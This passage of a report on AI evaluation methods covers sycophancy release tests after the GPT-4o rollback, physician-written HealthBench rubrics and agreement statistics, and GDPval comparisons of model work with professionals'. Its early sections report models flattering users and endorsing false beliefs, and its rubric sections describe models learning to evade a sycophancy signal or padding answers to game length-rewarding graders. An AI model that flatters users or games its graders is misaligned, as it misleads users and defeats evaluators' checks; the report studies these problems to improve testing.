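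OpenAI has not said how many testers had doubts about HH, or how often similar doubts had proved wrong. The episode is also famous because the testers were right, and companies do not publish post-mortems when a tester dislikes a model that the public is happy with.

Testers can also be wrong about what other people want. Model designers are an unusual group and may dislike a friendly tone that many users enjoy. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. OpenAI then let customers choose among several personalities. That choice is sensible for warmth, because users are the best judges of what they like. It does not settle whether a chatbot should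 endorse a false belief or a reckless plan, since the person who holds the belief is badly placed to judge the answer.

In the example above, a warning raises the chance that an update is bad from 10% to 23%. This would rarely justify cancelling the update, but it would justify investigating for a few days before releasing it to hundreds of millions of people. The tone team's complaint was also more specific than "slightly off", because it was about excessive validation, which an evaluator can count.

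### Turning the impression into a test

An evaluator could start by asking the testers for the conversations that bothered them and the exact sentences they objected to, then separate bad agreement from good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do this by labelling whether the user's claim is valid, then sorting the model's reply into one of seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation. They count a reply as inappropriate agreement only if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. A good test should also include true claims, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by contradicting every claim.

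People then have to check the grader. Meta's grader matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 examples, and expert labels on 93% of another 99. Neither figure corrects for chance agreement.

Finally, the evaluator decides what increase in inappropriate agreement would stop the release, then runs the old and new versions on the same prompts. If the old version agrees inappropriately 20% of the time and the new one 30%, about 290 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company could run this test in an afternoon once it has the prompts.

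How much sycophancy a test finds depends heavily on its prompts. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measured how often models gave undeserved praise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.9% of answers about moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% on economics questions and 0.3% on chemistry questions from a standard benchmark. GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% on moral reasoning. Most of the praise was for the user's work or conclusions, so a test that looked only for praise of the user would have missed most of it. Tests can also miss sycophancy if they leave out the information that ChatGPT remembers about users. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

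### What laboratories do now

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as a possible reason to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

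Laboratories can also train models against sycophancy directly. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, cites a document that covers the GPT-4o rollback and describes a reward signal for this purpose. Using such a signal is more dependable than relying on a general reward signal to outweigh users' taste for praise. But a model may learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery the signal detects, so the release test needs different prompts and, ideally, should still include people who talk to the model without a script.

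It is harder to find out how strict these checks are, because OpenAI's posts do not give a sycophancy score that would stop a release. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded the company's records on the subject, as Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported. Those records might show whether a tester's objection has delayed a launch since HH.

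## HealthBench: how physicians write and apply a rubric

The testers who doubted the GPT-4o update relied on their impressions of the model, without an agreed list of what a good answer should contain. HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025, tests how models answer health questions. Physicians wrote a rubric in advance for each conversation, listing what a good answer would include and what it should avoid, and an automated grader checked models' answers against these rubrics.

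### How the rubrics were built

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a Chinese counterpart, reports that models generated most of the conversations. The 262 physicians who worked on HealthBench had practised in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties. The geographic range is useful because good advice depends on local conditions, such as the distance to the nearest hospital.

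Each conversation has its own rubric, with a median of 11 criteria. Each criterion describes one thing an answer might do and is worth between −10 and +10 points. Negative criteria describe faults, so an answer that meets one loses points. Each criterion belongs to one of five groups: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication and following instructions.

The physicians set the points by judgement. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for ranking one criterion above another and no formal link to medical evidence. *GAPS* derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines. But Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position* that guidelines are fairly coarse and often hide uncertainty and differences between patients. A guideline can also confirm that a warning belongs in an answer without showing whether it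 deserves 5 points or 10.

Writing such rubrics takes a lot of expert time. For *ClinConsensus*, physicians spent about 8 to 16 hours writing each case, and colleagues spent another 2 to 4 hours checking it. Across 2,500 cases, the writing alone comes to roughly 30,000 hours. The project assigned roles by seniority, so for its largest batch, 100 attending physicians from major hospitals wrote the cases and 19 more senior physicians checked their quality.

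### From points to a score

An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains. The maximum counts only the points from positive criteria.

Suppose a user writes that their father, who takes a blood thinner, hit his head an hour ago and now has a headache. The rubric might be:

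| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency care now | +10 | Yes |
| Explains that blood thinners raise the risk of bleeding in the brain | +7 | No |
| Lists warning signs, such as confusion and vomiting | +5 | Yes |
| Suggests ibuprofen for the headache | −8 | Yes |

The answer earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points out of a possible 10 + 7 + 5 = 22, or about 32%. If it had not recommended ibuprofen, which can make bleeding worse, it would have scored 15/22, or 68%. If it had recommended ibuprofen but explained the risk of bleeding, it would have scored 14/22, or 64%, because the 7 points for the explanation would have nearly offset the 8-point penalty for the dangerous advice.

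How much a fault lowers the score also depends on the total points for the rubric's positive criteria. The 8-point penalty takes 36 percentage points off the score here, but it would take off only 8 if the positive criteria added up to 100. Two physicians who consider a mistake equally serious can therefore unintentionally penalize it very differently.

A score can also be negative if an answer has more faults than merits. The benchmark averages the scores for all conversations and then raises any negative average to zero.

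### Which criteria other physicians confirmed

OpenAI also published two smaller versions of the test. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations that models find difficult. HealthBench Consensus covers 3,671 conversations and uses 34 criteria, each general enough to apply to many conversations. A criterion is used for a conversation only if most of the physicians who considered it for that conversation agreed it was appropriate.

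These are some of the scores that OpenAI reported in 2025, in per cent:

| Model | All conversations | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 35 points on the full test but by only 7 on the Consensus version. The criteria with the most support among physicians therefore separate the models least, because nearly every answer meets them. The differences come mainly from more specific criteria, which fewer physicians have confirmed.

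High average scores can also hide bad answers. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that HealthBench scores fell by about a third in the worst case, and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

### How often physicians agree that an answer meets a criterion

Physicians can agree that a criterion is appropriate and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements that OpenAI collected from 186 physicians. Each judgement records whether one answer met one of the 34 consensus criteria, and in 94% of cases exactly two physicians judged the same answer and criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

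Much of the 77.5% agreement could be due to chance, because the verdict was "met" 77% of the time. If every case is treated as having two raters, chance agreement is 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.65, and kappa is only about 0.36. The same figures imply that a second physician agreed 85% of the time when the first chose "met", but only 51% of the time when the first chose "not met".

The average of those two figures, 0.68, is called macro F1, which OpenAI used to check its automated grader. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of the physicians' judgements but have a macro F1 of only 0.44. OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 against physicians, who scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme of the conversation. The grader matches a physician about as well as another physician does, though that is a modest standard. The check covers only the 34 general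 criteria, while most of the score comes from the thousands of specific ones. Those may be easier to grade, since it is usually clear whether an answer mentions ibuprofen, for example.

Harsh and lenient raters mattered little in HealthBench, though they were a serious problem in machine translation. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so adjusting for severity would achieve little. Physicians disagreed no less when they judged cases in their own specialty, but this was a weak test because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged.

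The clearest cause of disagreement was ambiguous or missing information in the conversation. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of these cases, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The rate was 13.4% where medicine itself had no clear answer, so medical uncertainty hardly mattered. This suggests that evaluators could improve agreement by adding detail to conversations, except those that leave out information to test whether the model asks for it. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may be random, but it is impossible to know how much because no physician judged the same case twice.

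*ClinConsensus* provides mixed evidence on whether physicians agree less as models improve. Two separate groups of physicians applied its rubrics to answers from 11 models. Their agreement, measured by macro F1, was 0.812 for GPT-5.2, the best model, and 0.803 for Grok 4.1 Fast, which scored far lower, but only 0.715 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came third. Physicians disagreed most about answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. A model's style may therefore affect agreement as much as its overall quality does.

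### Can physicians improve on a model's answer?

OpenAI also had physicians write answers to HealthBench conversations, and scored these answers with the same rubrics. Some physicians worked without AI. Others tried to improve on model answers. One group of these physicians received answers from September 2024 models, and another received answers from April 2025 models.

National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports that physicians working alone scored below the best models, but that those who started from the older models' answers improved them. Physicians did not improve the newer models' answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Within about seven months, physicians had stopped making improvements that the rubrics could detect.

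This is evidence that models had caught up with physicians at writing this kind of answer, but it is weaker evidence about medical judgement. OpenAI cautions that physicians do not normally write chatbot-style answers, as The Decoder notes. A doctor who tells the user in two sentences to take their father to hospital may have given excellent advice, but would earn only 10 of the 22 points in the example above. Physicians are used to patients who can ask a follow-up question, whereas the rubric credits only what the written answer contains.

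The newer answers also left room for improvement, as o3, a model from April 2025, missed about 40% of the available points on the full test. Physicians had written the criteria for those points, yet other physicians who read the models' answers did not manage to add what was missing. One likely reason is that any one physician may overlook a point that a colleague considers essential, and the person editing an answer presumably did not have the rubric. It may also be easier to list what an answer needs than to write one that meets every requirement. If so, experts can remain useful as judges after they can no longer write better answers than the models.

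Kaul and Khurshid argue, however, that treating experts' opinions as the truth makes it hard to recognise a model that surpasses every expert. If a model recommended a better treatment than the physicians knew of, it would earn no credit under their rubric, or even lose points. Kaul and Khurshid want evaluations to use data on what happened to real patients after treatment. Where such data exist, they would be a stronger test of medical advice, but they would not show whether an explanation was clear or kind.

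### Newer versions and scores

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests work that clinicians do. It covers consultations, documentation and medical research, and physicians wrote the conversations, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. The first scores appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*:

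| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians (using GPT-5.4) | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The physicians had unlimited time and could use the internet. They did about as well as Gemini and scored 4.4 points below GPT-5.4, both general models. They were much further behind OpenAI's specialised product.

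Scores have risen since. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4 when it appeared in September 2026, compared with 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 60.5 for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the software company Vellum. Such small gaps call for caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company revised Astra's HealthBench results on 22 September because it had set up the earlier runs incorrectly. Newer models also do not always score higher. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 56.6, about four points below Fable 5.

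### Criteria that reward length

The September scores include a correction for length. A longer answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion, and a rubric rarely takes points off for an extra paragraph. OpenAI therefore introduced an adjustment with HealthBench Professional, which *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), a paper on a medical model, gives as:

adjusted score = s − c × (length − 2,000)

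Here s is the original score as a fraction, the length is in characters, and c is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional and 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard. Every 1,000 characters above 2,000 lowers the score by 2.9 points on the first test and 7.8 on the second. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking, so which model scores higher can depend on how heavily the formula penalizes length. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. The formula implies original scores of about 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for Sol. After the adjustment, KMed-31B scored 25 and Sol 41.

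Suppose a model could add a 200-character remark that has a one in ten chance of meeting a 5-point criterion, in a rubric worth 50 points. The expected gain is 1 percentage point. The length penalty for the remark is 0.6 percentage points on HealthBench Professional and 1.6 on HealthBench Hard, so adding it raises the expected score only on HealthBench Professional. Like the Arena's style control, a fixed penalty for length can also penalise an answer that is long because the question needs it. An evaluator who thinks concision matters for a particular question could instead write a criterion about it.

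### One requirement per criterion

A broad criterion, such as "gives safe and complete advice about the head injury", leaves each rater to decide how to score an answer that is safe but incomplete. Narrow criteria avoid this. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), every criterion is a yes-or-no question about exactly one requirement. For *SWE Atlas*, a test of software engineering, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had three experts review each rubric and deleted any criterion that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

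Splitting a criterion can also change its weight by accident. If the writer of the head-injury rubric replaced "lists warning signs" (+5) with five separate signs worth 3 points each, the signs would together be worth 15 points, more than the criterion for sending the father to hospital. An answer that listed every sign but never mentioned emergency care would rise from 5/22, or 23%, to 15/32, or 47%. Deciding how much a topic is worth before dividing it into criteria is therefore safer.

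Double counting has a similar effect. If the original rubric also gave 8 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, one sentence could earn 18 of the 30 points. A writer can check for overlap by asking whether any sensible answer would meet one criterion and fail the other. The same problem arises with opposite criteria, such as +10 for warning against ibuprofen and −8 for recommending it. Using both is reasonable if the writer wants an answer that doesn't mention ibuprofen to score between the two, but the difference between the right and wrong advice is then 18 points.

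### When some criteria are essential

Adding up points lets an answer offset a serious omission with several minor virtues. In *ClinConsensus*, 11 models met 60.2% of generic criteria, such as including a disclaimer, but only 38.8% of those about the clinical details of the case. *ClinConsensus* therefore gives an answer no credit unless it meets at least 10 of its 30 criteria. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of all criteria, but its score fell to 32.9% with this threshold.

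*SWE Atlas* is stricter, since an answer must meet every essential criterion to pass. In one task, the model had to explain why replies to some emails reached the wrong user. GPT-5.4 reproduced the fault precisely but failed because it never tested what happened when no user matched. Grading with the rubrics also revealed problems that ordinary software tests missed. When models reorganised existing code, 60–80% of their attempts passed the tests, but the share that met every essential criterion was 15 to 40 percentage points lower.

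A threshold makes sense for deciding whether an answer is good enough to use, but it is less suitable for measuring gradual progress because a near miss scores the same as a complete failure. Under the rules of *ClinConsensus*, 2,608 answers that met eight or nine criteria scored zero, the same as an answer that meets none.

### Rubrics written by people and by models

Because physicians' time is expensive, evaluators often ask a model to write the rubric. Zhang and colleagues tested how well this works on 1,147 pairs of answers where they already knew which one people preferred. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined the two versions.

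For a sample of 100 pairs, the researchers then asked two people to choose the better answer using either the human rubric or one written by Google's Gemini. They gave Gemini the same task:

| Who judged | With the human rubric | With Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Replacing the rubric made a much bigger difference than replacing the judge. With Gemini's rubrics, people did little better than the 50% they would get by guessing.

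The generated rubrics often missed requirements that the user had not stated. One user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, but the generated one checked the arithmetic and so favoured an answer that assumed 3%. Across five generation methods, models reproduced only 26–54% of the human criteria, more than half of the criteria they wrote matched none of the human ones, and generating more rubrics did not help.

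The gap is probably smaller for ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately looked for difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Without a rubric, several automated graders did worse than chance on these pairs. The study did not test people without a rubric, so it cannot show whether a bad rubric is worse for them than none. Automated graders did a little better even with their own rubrics. GPT-5.1's accuracy was 51.5% without a rubric, 54.6% with its own and 82.9% with the human one.

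A good rubric does not guarantee good judgement, however. One request asked for a screenplay about a real professional quarterback, and neither answer met that requirement. The automated grader identified this but chose the answer that met more of the other criteria. The rubric did not specify how to choose when every answer fails an essential requirement.

### Analytic and holistic rubrics

HealthBench uses an analytic rubric, in which the rater judges each criterion separately. With a holistic rubric, the rater considers all the criteria together and gives one overall score. In essay grading, a holistic rubric lets teachers reward an essay whose parts work well together, while an analytic one shows whether a weak essay's problem is organisation or word choice.

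In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) studied how changes to a rubric affect automated graders' agreement with people. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 graded school essays and models' responses to instructions using original or edited rubrics, and the study compared their scores with existing human ones. The edits included adding background information and three example essays, and asking about each criterion in a separate request. Overall, examples and background information increased agreement, while more complex criteria tended to reduce it.

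But the same edit could help one grader and harm another. These figures are rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between the grader's scores and the human raters' scores for one set of argumentative essays. Both versions asked about each criterion separately, and the edited one added context and examples:

| Criterion | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, edited | Llama, original | Llama, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
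| Ideas | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Organisation | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
| Word choice | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.507 |

An evaluator who changes the grader therefore needs to check the rubric again, even if its wording stays the same. Both models in this study are now old, and newer graders may respond differently.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using a rubric on essays, biology questions and safety tests. Giving the grader the whole rubric at once and asking for one score worked best, and reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with basic automated graders. Splitting the rubric into smaller criteria and combining the results consistently did worse than simpler methods.

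This does not necessarily conflict with the findings of Huynh and colleagues, who compared a grader's score for organisation with a person's, while Dev and colleagues needed a single grade that matched an expert's. A grader can judge every part well and still get the total wrong if the formula for combining the parts differs from how experts weigh them. HealthBench avoids this problem by defining the total as the sum of its points, but that leaves open whether physicians would rank whole answers in the same order. JudgmentBench, a study of lawyers, addresses a similar question by having experts use both rubrics and direct comparisons on the same tasks.

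### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers now also use rubrics in reinforcement learning, where an automated grader scores responses against a rubric and the scores serve as the reward. This gives them a detailed reward for tasks without an answer key, such as medical advice.

A gap in a rubric does more harm when the rubric is used for training. Suppose the head-injury rubric did not penalise ibuprofen. In a test, one answer would score 68% instead of 32%, and a physician who read it might notice the mistake. In training, the rubric would not discourage the model from suggesting ibuprofen, and could reinforce the suggestion if it tended to appear alongside features that earn points. Similarly, a model trained on the generated rubric for the savings question would learn to invent an interest rate instead of asking for one.

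Rubrics that reward length would likewise teach a model to write longer answers to every question. Scores on a similar test would then rise, because the test would have the same gap as the training. One safeguard is to have physicians read a sample of the trained model's answers without a rubric and write down anything that bothers them. Their objections can then become new criteria. According to *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, OpenAI has physicians review example answers as well as define its measurements.

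## GDPval: professionals compare model work with human work

HealthBench scores an answer against criteria that physicians wrote in advance. In GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, a professional compares a model's work with that of another professional in the same occupation and judges which is better. Graders can therefore consider faults that nobody listed beforehand, but the result depends on whose work the model's is compared with.

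### The tasks and the professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI chose nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP, then picked the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each sector. The occupations include lawyers, nurses, concierges and private detectives. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and its 2025 results come from these.

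Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that the task's writer produced. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* shows one request, for a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The plan must show where every microphone and loudspeaker goes and include a numbered list of inputs and outputs. Anyone can check whether the list matches the drawing, but only someone who has worked on a stage can judge whether a crew could set up from it. Half of the public tasks would take a professional at least five hours, and the longest would take 100.

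A revised version of the paper, *GDPVAL* by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, explains how OpenAI chose these professionals. They needed at least four years of full-time experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. About one in ten applicants passed the screening, which included an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Graders also completed a questionnaire about their occupation. Live training calls covered grading standards, example tasks and common errors. Pay started at $40 an hour, and OpenAI occasionally offered bonuses for completing more work, subject to quality checks. These bonuses are a mild concern because grading requires careful reading.

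### Why blinding was incomplete

Graders saw the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model did each public task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which took roughly 2,000 hours of professional time or more.

OpenAI also removed model names from the files but did not change style or content. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may have recognised some models anyway. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

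They do not estimate how much this affected the results. If graders recognised the model's work in half of all comparisons, and in those comparisons prejudice against machine-written work denied it one in ten of the wins it deserved, a model that deserved a 50% win rate would get 47.5%. Graders who were impressed by models could also be biased in their favour.

An evaluator can investigate this by asking graders, after each verdict, which deliverable they think a model made. If those who guess correctly favour the human work more than the others do, the reason may be prejudice, or it may be that poor machine work is easier to recognise. Rewriting everything in one neutral style would hide the source better, but it would also remove some of the qualities graders are supposed to judge.

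### What the graders' reasons showed

Graders explained each choice in writing. Patwardhan and colleagues read these explanations, settled on three broad categories of failure, and had a model sort the explanations into narrower types. These are the totals for each category, as a percentage of all samples:

| Failure | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
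| Not following instructions | 8.5 | 10.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |
| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

The models differed most in how well they followed instructions. Responses from Gemini and Grok often referred to an output file that was missing or in the wrong format. Claude did particularly well on document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on plain text.

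The classification is too unstable to support finer distinctions. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting. In the revised table, GPT-5 has more instruction failures than Claude, and more instruction failures than formatting failures. The categories also leave a lot out. Claude lost 52% of its comparisons, but its three figures add up to about 15%, so most of its losses had another or an unclear explanation.

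The low rate of factual errors is encouraging, but it includes only errors that graders noticed and mentioned. A wrong formula in a spreadsheet may take much longer to find than overlapping text on a slide. Graders spent an hour or two assessing work that takes a professional about seven hours on average. They were probably more careful than the crowd raters who overlooked most factual errors in confident answers, but the study did not plant known errors to test this.

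Appearance affected the verdicts. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a long prompt about checking its files, which eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. The prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points, presumably without adding to its professional knowledge.

OpenAI also asked other professionals to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 29% of its deliverables as unfit for use, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of cases, they thought GPT-5's version was better than the human one. In the remaining cases, nearly half of the total, the model's work was acceptable but weaker. All of these count equally as losses in an ordinary win rate.

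### The agreement index

Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement with an index of their own. A verdict H is 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders:

agreement = mean of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

If three graders give a deliverable 1, 1 and 0.5, the agreement scores for the three pairs are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, an average of 67%. Across the public tasks, average agreement between professionals was 70.8%. Agreement between professionals and an automated grader based on GPT-5, which also received a rubric, was 65.7%. The two figures are fairly comparable because both measure agreement between pairs of individual verdicts.

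Random answers also score well on this index. If two raters choose among the three scores at random, each equally often, then of the nine equally likely pairs, three match exactly and score 1, four are half a point apart and score 0.5, and two are opposites and score 0. The average is (3 + 2) / 9, or 55.6%. Measured from that baseline, the professionals achieved (70.8 − 55.6) / (100 − 55.6) = 0.34 of the possible improvement over chance, and the automated grader achieved 0.23. The grader therefore reached only about two-thirds of the professionals' agreement beyond chance, although the paper describes it as "only 5% below" them.

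A grader can also score well on the index without taking sides. One that answered "tie" every time would score 66.7% against a rater who used the three scores equally often, slightly more than the automated grader achieved. Against raters who called a tie only one time in ten, it would score 55%. Readers therefore need to know how often graders called ties to interpret the index.

Patwardhan and colleagues did not use kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which they consider less applicable because the verdicts are ordinal. This is a weak reason, since alpha has an ordinal form. Their own index assumes more than an order by treating a tie as exactly halfway between a win and a loss, but it doesn't correct for chance. They could have calculated that correction from the shares of wins, ties and losses.

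The prevalence problem would have been a better reason, but even then, reporting alpha alongside the raw index would have cost nothing.

### Why agreement was lower for better models

Professionals agreed with one another most when grading the least capable models, and the automated grader also agreed with professionals most on those models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that graders can more easily tell weak models' outputs from human work and are less likely to choose them. Every grader notices when a model omits the spreadsheet, but when both spreadsheets are sound, one accountant may prefer the clearer summary and another the fuller notes.

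Part of the decline is purely arithmetical, however. Weak models lose nearly every comparison, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Ignoring ties, the chance of a match is w² + (1 − w)², where w is the model's win rate:

| Model's win rate | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 78% |
| 39.0% (GPT-5) | 52% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 85% | 75% |

The index could therefore drop by about 26 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5 even if graders' ability to tell good work from bad did not change. It should also rise again once models win most comparisons, but that would not mean the graders had improved. Without the shares of verdicts for each model, we cannot tell how much of the observed decline came from this effect and how much from model and human work becoming closer in quality.

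Recognisable styles may also have contributed to the agreement between graders. Graders who recognise machine work and share a dislike of it will agree with one another, whatever its quality.

The automated grader also agreed less often with professionals on capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own outputs. It was therefore least reliable for the models that OpenAI would most want to compare with rivals.

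GDPval shows that recruiting experienced people from the right occupation is not enough to produce consensus. Because it had no non-expert graders, it cannot show whether professionals are better than other people at judging between pieces of work of similar quality.

### Results since 2025

In the original results, Claude Opus 4.1 came first, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals' work. That figure is now out of date. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, according to Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*. A conference poster, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' *GDPval* (2026), puts several models above 50% and the best at roughly 74%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) listed these scores:

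| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Professionals graded the 2025 results. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company's automated grader was not yet reliable enough to replace them. The poster also describes comparisons by experts, so its 74% presumably comes from people. OpenAI did not identify the graders when it announced the April scores. Their identity matters because GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by only 4.6 points, and a grader with a slight preference for OpenAI's style could account for that lead.

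OpenAI then stopped reporting comparisons with professionals in its main launch tables. For GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI instead listed Elo ratings from GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's September launch tables for GPT-6 Astra include neither version of GDPval.

GDPval-AA uses OpenAI's tasks but compares models with each other. Artificial Analysis says the comparisons are blind but doesn't say who or what judges them. The judges are very unlikely to be human professionals, since a single comparison on each of the 220 tasks would take over 200 hours. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each rating had a margin of error of at least 25 points, so the order of these three is unreliable.

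The two versions of the test can produce very different results for the same models. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the April scores of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against professionals imply that GPT-5.5 would beat Gemini about 73% of the time. The GDPval-AA ratings that OpenAI published in July put the two models 531 points apart, which implies a 96% win rate. The difference may come from the software that ran the models, the treatment of ties or the judge. An automated judge that applies the same criteria consistently can prefer a modestly better model on nearly every task, while professionals with varied tastes would split their votes.

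### What a win rate means when models usually win

GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% includes ties, so its work was rated better than the professionals' less often than that. Epoch AI, which reproduces the public leaderboard, shows wins alone by default and offers wins plus ties as an alternative. If a model and the professionals were equally good and tied in 20% of comparisons, each would win 40%, and the model would score 60% on wins plus ties. A model can therefore pass 50% on the combined measure before it has caught up with the professionals.

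Noise among graders also limits how high a win rate can go. If every task has one right verdict, nobody calls a tie, and each grader finds the right verdict with probability q, then two graders agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This equals the observed 70.8% when q is about 0.82. With such graders, a model that was better on every task would win only about 82% of the time.

Real graders make fewer mistakes when the difference is large, so the limit is not fixed at 82%. But the April scores are high enough that the remaining losses could be largely noise. Professionals who took a second look at GPT-5's losses reversed 23% of them, which supports this. Both of OpenAI's Pro models also scored slightly below the less powerful standard versions, which is suspicious. With 220 tasks and one verdict each, the standard error would be about 2.4 points, so these gaps are too small to interpret.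 A test in this condition can no longer rank good models, though it can still identify a bad one.

Patwardhan and colleagues argue that GDPval has no upper limit because evaluators can replace the human work with work from increasingly strong models. GDPval-AA similarly compares models with each other, which makes the differences between them visible again but no longer measures them against professional standards. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly 150 points ahead of GPT-5.2, which implies a win rate of about 70%. An accountancy firm could use that number to choose between the two models, but not to decide whether either model's tax returns were good enough to send.

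Evaluators could instead compare models with stronger human work, such as the best of five professionals' attempts. At present, a model has to beat one person's work on a task with full instructions, although finding out what a client wants is a large part of many of these jobs. Graders considered 89% of the public tasks well specified. GPT-5 did worse in an experiment that cut the prompts to 42% of their original length and left it to work out the missing context.

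The remaining losses also matter more as people come to rely on models. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time needed when a professional tries a model once, reviews its work and redoes it if necessary:

time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

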